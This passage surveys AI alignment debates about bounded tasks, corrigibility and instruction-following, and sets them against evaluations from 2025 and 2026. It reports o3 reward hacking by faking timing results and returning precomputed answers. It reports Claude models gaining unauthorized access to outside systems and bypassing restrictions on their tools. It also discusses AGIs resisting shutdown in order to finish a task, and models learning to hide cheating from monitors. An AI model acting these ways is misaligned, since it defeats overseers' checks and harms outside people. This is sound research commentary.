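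The barrels are harder to deal with, since no way of handling the first nine answers reveals what is in the tenth barrel. How much this matters depends on what the barrel contains. Christiano's argument is strong for death, which users reject in almost every context, but weaker for anything the user has never had to judge.

### Proposals approved by mistake

Yudkowsky also objects that, even if every prediction is correct, an AI that searches for the proposal its user is most likely to approve may find one that the user would approve by mistake. That proposal may kill the user.

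Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user would score 1,000 harmless burrito plans 9 out of 10. Another 10 plans are deadly but exploit a blind spot in the user's judgement, so the user would score them 10. An AI that picks at random among plans scoring at least 9 chooses a deadly one about 1% of the time, while an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan always does. Both AIs predict the user's scores perfectly. As with User2's button, the problem comes from pursuing the user's judgement where it is wrong.

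Christiano concedes that something may go wrong if an AI optimizes its plans to get past a classifier of objectionable instructions, but says that such optimization "should never ever happen". The pseudo-genie predicts which order the user would give instead of searching for the order that would score highest, so it has no reason to look for the classifier's blind spots. He adds that relying on approval instead of imitation may raise further concerns, depending on the design.

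Yudkowsky's objection therefore works against an AI that maximizes predicted approval, but not against the pseudo-genie. However, the pseudo-genie has to carry out the orders it predicts using the planning abilities of the original AGI, which Christiano has assumed to be safe. Yudkowsky complains about this kind of assumption. He says that a design that did important work and killed people only when it made a factual error would already be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI".

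### How strong the judge has to be

A judge who could recognize the deadly plans would remove the danger. In another Arbital thread, Christiano says he feels hopeless about getting an AI to generalize "burrito" from examples in the way people intend. He would rather define a burrito as whatever some process would identify as one, given enough time, provided that people can actually run the process. With that process as the judge, an AI could earn a high reward by learning what it would definitely accept and making that, and nobody would have to design conservative concepts separately.

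Someone replying to Christiano asks whether he is assuming a machine that nobody can tamper with and that detects poisons its builders didn't know about. Christiano writes on Arbital that the key question is whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or only "modestly more powerful than the burrito producer". He agrees that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build. He thinks a modest advantage is probably enough, though he isn't certain.

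His case for this rests partly on the resources the judge can use. If the judge checks only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each check as the producer uses on a burrito, and the checks still increase the total by only 50% (0.01 × 50 = 0.5). The judge can also evaluate the steps of a plan before the producer takes them, inspect the producer's computation, and change the producer's training to make that computation easier to understand.

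The producer might still think of a trick that doesn't occur to a smarter judge. Christiano called this the biggest open problem for his approach at the time, and his 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge deals with a closely related problem. Because his judge also looks inside the producer, the impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out his approach, but he hadn't shown how a judge could reliably recognize what it found there.

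### Two identical strawberries

The burrito task doesn't require much intelligence, so Yudkowsky uses a harder one to make a different point. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript, he says that almost all of the alignment problem is contained in getting an AI to make two strawberries identical at the cellular but not the molecular level. This is a different example from the strawberry on the pedestal.

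In the version that Soares discusses in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI has to place the two strawberries on a plate "and then do nothing else". He gives a reason for each part. Copying a strawberry cell by cell forces the AI to be highly capable, since, as Yudkowsky says, it would have to invent its own biotechnology. If the AI copies a strawberry rather than doing something else, its makers have shown they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, either it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it doesn't resist correction or shutdown, or it has learned a delicate human notion of inaction.

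The task involves no moral dilemma, but Yudkowsky thinks the AI would still find it convenient to build other superintelligences, prevent anyone from switching it off and put giant fortresses around the strawberries, to make success slightly more certain. The broom kept fetching buckets for the same reason. He sees a deeper difficulty in giving an advanced AI any chosen goal. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but people ended up with hundreds of other goals. Soares imagines a company whose AI obeys English instructions, accepts removal from video games and refrains from strip-mining in *Minecraft*. He predicts that this good behaviour will stop once the AI becomes capable far outside its training, because capabilities generalize further than alignment does.

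Yudkowsky puts the strawberry task at "90% of the work, if not 99%". Taken literally, that means a bounded task saves between 1% and 10% of the work, which is close to the inconvenient possibility he mentioned to Christiano. This estimate doesn't contradict his view of the burrito, because if conveying the goal is a small part of the job, a task may be much easier to convey than human values but only slightly easier to build a safe AGI for.

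Soares likewise thinks it is harder to work out how to aim an AGI at all than where to aim it. He still recommends simple, limited goals for the first AGI. Even the indirect goal of finding out what people value seems prohibitively difficult to him under time pressure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says that matching exact human values is not the lethal difficulty he has in mind.

### Objections to the strawberry task

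One commenter on Soares's article doubts that the task is a reasonable test. Some 155,000 people die every day, the commenter argues, and an AI that cared about people would try to help them after finishing the strawberries. An AI with good values could therefore fail the test, and passing it might be harder than achieving the kind of alignment that people need to survive. The commenter is right that the test doesn't measure good values. But a task-directed AGI needs to stop when its task is complete, however much good it could do by continuing, and the test does measure that.

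The same commenter thinks training is unlikely to produce a mind that wants only one thing, because it builds up many habits of thought that become active in particular circumstances. In the commenter's example, an AI that had learned to breed one puppy would repeat the thinking that led to the first and breed a second, and would realize that it had to preserve itself to breed more. The commenter expects an AGI that makes lots of dogs to be far easier to build than one that passes the strawberry test, since people already show that intelligent beings can care about dogs.

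This is a plausible account of why stopping is hard, although the commenter offers it as an intuition and no experiment supports it. But it doesn't make the dog-loving AGI a substitute for a bounded one. "Lots of dogs" has no natural end, just like "as many paperclips as possible", so the dog-loving AGI would be easier to build because it drops the requirement that makes a task bounded.

Another commenter complains that "nothing else" has no clear meaning. The AI has to get the atoms for the strawberry from somewhere, and even research done entirely in simulation uses energy. This commenter prefers a test in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee with the tools it finds there, since people could easily check for effects outside the home.

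A reply interprets "nothing else" as a ban on steering or directly changing the large-scale state of the world. People could put the necessary resources in a room, or in a football stadium if they needed more space, and the AI would work with those. The reply rejects the coffee test as much too easy, because a far less intelligent robot could pass it and people could oversee every step. This interpretation of "nothing else" answers the complaint about atoms and electricity, but someone must still decide which indirect effects outside the stadium count as steering the world, which is again the problem of measuring impact.

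Commenters also disagree about whether corrigibility or human values is the easier target. One compares human values to a teacup and corrigibility to a swimming pool on top of a mountain. The pool is much easier to hit, but an AI that misses it slides all the way down. Another thinks that corrigibility generalizes very badly and that people's ways of weighing values against each other generalize well, but admits to having argued this poorly so far.

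A third commenter proposes that the AI learn the user's preferences directly, and expects this to be easier than MIRI's combination of a narrow task and corrigibility. The AI would consider only what the user did before the AI existed, so it couldn't improve its score by manipulating the user. It would still have to interpret any mistakes the user had already made.

MIRI has not softened its position on corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* presents material connected with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says that AIs merely trained to be corrigible are liable to learn "brittle proxies for corrigibility", which look good in training and go badly wrong in a more powerful system. It also describes corrigibility as contrary in many ways to everything else that developers train for. MIRI and the commenter with the puppies agree that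 "do nothing else" is an unnatural thing to ask of a trained mind, but the commenter concludes that researchers should study a different goal, while MIRI takes it as a reason to expect disaster.

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes one of the book's central arguments. A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 already seemed to meet the criteria for corrigibility, although nobody had solved the mathematical problem that Arbital treats as a prerequisite.

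## Whether models that follow instructions have solved the problem

Language models now usually do roughly what people mean by an ordinary request, although nobody ever wrote down a definition of "strawberry". The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should convince MIRI that specifying goals is easier than it had portrayed. His evidence was that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, even when that differed from what he literally wrote.

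Barnett's argument is about value identification as a whole. He thinks a solution would be a function that people can consult about the value of any outcome. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, since it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 answers in words that people can check, and its judgement approaches an average person's. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model that also handles images whether an outcome was good, and that its answers would be an adequate value function. Task identification requires less, so if he is right about values, identifying tasks should be easier still.

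He points out that someone can fail to follow your instructions because the instructions don't capture what you want, or because the person doesn't want to obey. He thinks MIRI expected both to be hard problems for AI. Soares, for instance, called the flooding broom a fairly realistic depiction of AI and partly blamed Mickey's incomplete objective. Barnett forecast that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at "any other functionally similar tasks".

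He suspects that MIRI overrated the difficulty because it expected AIs to understand language only shortly before AGI arrived, too late for that understanding to help. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

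### A mother in a burning building

Critics of MIRI often cite Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its user can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own probability of a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1 that a fair coin comes up tails.

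Yudkowsky imagines using a device that can reset time when events don't go as specified to save your elderly mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take orders in English, so you show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each added rule prevents one bad outcome but leaves countless others possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He is more hopeful in his 2016 pages on tasks, because there he adds low impact and checks with the user.

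Some readers treat the essay as a failed prediction because a language model can easily say that blowing up the building is not a rescue. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky calls this a misrepresentation, since the essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values and the device in the story isn't an AI. In a longer comment, he uses 13,333 bits as an illustration and says that anything between a hundred and a billion would make the same point. The system's goals have to include that information. He always expected a superintelligence to know it, and says that in 2007 he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes" if asked whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about such a rescue.

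An agent can predict what someone wants without wanting to bring it about. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what his victim would like and do something else. The essay doesn't cover how hard it is to get the bits into an AI's preferences, and Yudkowsky allows that, as far as the essay shows, people might only have to type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. He argues elsewhere that it is hard, for example in item 19 of his 2022 list.

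### Executing an order

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Barnett says that language models carry out instructions as people intend them, which is more than understanding them. He had never accused MIRI of expecting AIs to misunderstand people. Another commenter agrees but mentions an exception. When asked for an unrhymed poem, models sometimes wrote one that rhymed, even though they may well have known that the user didn't want this.

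Barnett also asks at what level of ability Yudkowsky expects the misinterpretations to begin, and he suggests observations that might count against Yudkowsky's theory. One would be a model that matches a 99th-percentile person on long tasks at a computer, generally carries out instructions as intended with no sign of blatant disobedience, and lets people shut it down or modify it. (Another would be shops selling duplicated strawberries while everyone is still alive.)

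Yudkowsky objects that nobody can put a value function directly into an AI. Something physical has to convey the function's outputs, and the AI could come to pursue that physical thing instead, as with User2's button. Barnett is more optimistic that supervisors can keep control, partly because checking work tends to be easier than doing it.

Much of this dispute is about what MIRI believed in 2016, which experiments on language models can't settle. Experiments can show whether a model understands its task, whether it asks when an instruction is ambiguous, and whether it pursues the task as it understands it.

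### Ten answers of "no"

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested both whether models understand the intended task and whether they pursue it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mainly covers OpenAI's model o3 working on software and AI research tasks. Reward hacking here means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup instead of solving the problem. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program appeared almost infinitely fast.

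METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. In the narrow sense, o3 had identified the task, since it could recognize that its own result didn't count. Older systems that cheated could not do this. For example, an AI that exploited the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't have recognized that it was cheating.

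An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's intention while it worked. Some evidence about its reasoning comes from OpenAI, which ran a classifier built by METR over 2,752 earlier queries and shared the 15 records that looked most suspicious, along with 10 random ones. The flagged records contained reasoning about how to exploit the task. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits matched what the user wanted, so its understanding also had gaps.

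Clearer instructions barely helped. METR added one of four instructions to another task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to reward hack. o3 still planned to hack in most runs when told to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thinks it could probably tell that this high-stakes scenario was contrived. With 20 runs, the standard error on the 14-of-20 result is about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

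This was one task on which o3 was especially prone to cheat. Across all of HCAST, one of the two sets of tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. The rate on RE-Bench, the other set, was more than 43 times higher, or at least 30%. METR's possible explanations include that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench and that those tasks may be harder. Differences in detection may also explain part of the gap, since METR read every run of the RE-Bench tasks where it had found hacking but relied on another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

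These results support Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting more than they support Barnett's claim about execution, at least where a program awards the score. The score corresponds to User2's button, and the intended task to the strawberry. o3 pursued the score even though it could say that this wasn't the intended task. It earned no reward from METR's scores, so it had presumably learned to pursue scores in training. But the low rate of this behavior on HCAST fits Barnett's experience that models usually try to do what people ask.

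### When the order leaves something open

A bounded AGI can ask its user about an ambiguous order, but asking would not have prevented o3's worst cheating, because o3 already knew what the user intended. Asking could help in cases like the Claude Code test, where the agent overreached more often when its instructions no longer said what it was authorized to do. An agent that asked whenever it was unsure of its limits would not have needed the instructions to state them.

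Some of the cases that METR found hard to classify also look like failures to ask the user a question. In one programming task, o3 often wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers to a set of contest problems and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but wasn't sure that trying to read answers that don't exist is really cheating. Asking the user would have corrected the assumption.

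Another task allowed only a small set of operations, but models often used forbidden ones and scored well. METR couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting a weakness in the scoring or had forgotten the rule. Asking for permission first would at least have shown that a model remembered it. But METR designed these tasks to measure how well models work on their own, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would ask an available user.

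### Overreach in 2026

The most serious failures of 2026 came from cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators turn off some of a model's safeguards. In a standard exercise called *capture the flag*, the model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave this exercise to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organizations.

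In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Because the models had false information about their situation, these incidents are weaker evidence of disobedience than the British test.

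Even so, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems besides a failure of operational security: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second resembles the example of the AGI that robs someone to get a strawberry. Motivated reasoning is harder to classify, because a model that reasons its way to a convenient interpretation of its instructions has failed partly at understanding them and partly at following them.

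Similar behaviour occurred outside these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

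It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of getting around restrictions at less than 0.01% of completions. Even at that rate, 10 million completions could include up to 1,000 cases. One cannot compare this rate directly with the British exercise's 9 runs in 43, because a run may contain many completions and the exercise called for hacking.

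In all these cases, the models overreached while working on a task a person had given them. Anthropic has also studied simulated workplaces in which models acted on their own motives against the user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Even a perfectly clear explanation of the task would not fix that problem.

Barnett's cauldron forecast has held up as far as understanding the goal is concerned. A current model would hardly need to be told that Mickey didn't want a flooded workshop. But the security tests resemble the cauldron case in that the models did far too much to achieve a small, well-defined goal. The models of 2025 and 2026 also don't meet his proposed standard of no blatant disobedience, since o3 kept planning to cheat after METR told it not to.

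### Instruction-following as the goal

Developers could respond by making obedience to instructions the AI's central aim. The alignment researcher Seth Herd argues for this in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). His ideal AGI would "do what I mean and check", like a good employee. A good employee who is asked to prepare a report for the first time says which report they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If asked to raise sales of one product, they don't take customers from another, because the boss might not want that.

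If the goal is for an AGI to follow instructions, developers don't have to settle ethics before they launch it. The goal also covers orders to stop and to tell the truth, so people could use a partly aligned AGI to find out what is wrong with it. Herd estimates that current models understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, with independent errors, a model would understand ten orders in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so it matters that its understanding is checked. People also need time to ask questions and re-engineer the system, and Herd assumes they will have it because AGI will take months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability. If progress were much faster, he says, the risks might rule the scheme out.

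Herd himself raises the main objection in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). Training rewards a model for carrying out the last instruction it received. If an AGI is told to fetch coffee and cares about that above all, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its orders, because either would keep the coffee from arriving. An order to stop works only if the AGI lets its user give that order.

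Herd's best fix is to make the AGI prioritize the next instruction over the current one. But an AGI whose top goal is to receive further instructions has a reason to avoid permanent shutdown. He therefore ranks shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the current instruction third. He admits this feels like "a clumsy hack", but he thinks developers might well try it, since current models handle ranked goals fairly well.

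Herd now thinks instruction-following is harder than he first believed but still probably easier than full value alignment. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and Herd worries about how these aims would interact in an AGI that remembers its own conclusions about what its goals mean. One commenter on the article adds that obedience does not protect people whom an order might harm. As requests become more complex, the model would have to weigh the consequences for others, which requires a good grasp of human values. This brings back part of the larger problem that tasks were meant to avoid.

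### What success on current tasks says about stronger systems

People sympathetic to MIRI can reply that Bostrom expected AIs to become easier to direct until they were strong enough to seize power. If he was right, good behaviour from weak systems proves little. Critics answer that this defends the theory only if today's models are pretending to be helpful. o3's conduct supports the critics. It described its exploits openly in its output, and METR found them easy to spot. A system hiding its aims until it became stronger would have little reason to do that.

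But even without any pretence, good behaviour can fail to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, as Soares predicts, and tests on familiar tasks can't rule this out. The trend across models doesn't settle the question either. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models. But *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. (The testers had written the beginning of the model's response, so these figures don't describe normal use.) Mythos 5 later overreached in a fifth of the British runs.

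Falling rates of visible cheating will also become harder to interpret. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and METR notes that OpenAI has seen this happen. METR suggests fixing the scoring flaw instead of penalizing the model, and checking more carefully if blatant cheating disappears.

The strongest reason for optimism, given by a commenter in the discussion with Yudkowsky, is that AI came to understand what people want before it became capable enough to be lethal. An AI needs this understanding before it can care about what people want, and the old fear was that any AI that had it would already be that capable. Developers can now make this understanding a target of training while their systems are still weak enough to correct. The commenter adds that a model could reach that target through real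 caring, through deception or in some other way, and these may look the same as long as they produce the same behaviour.
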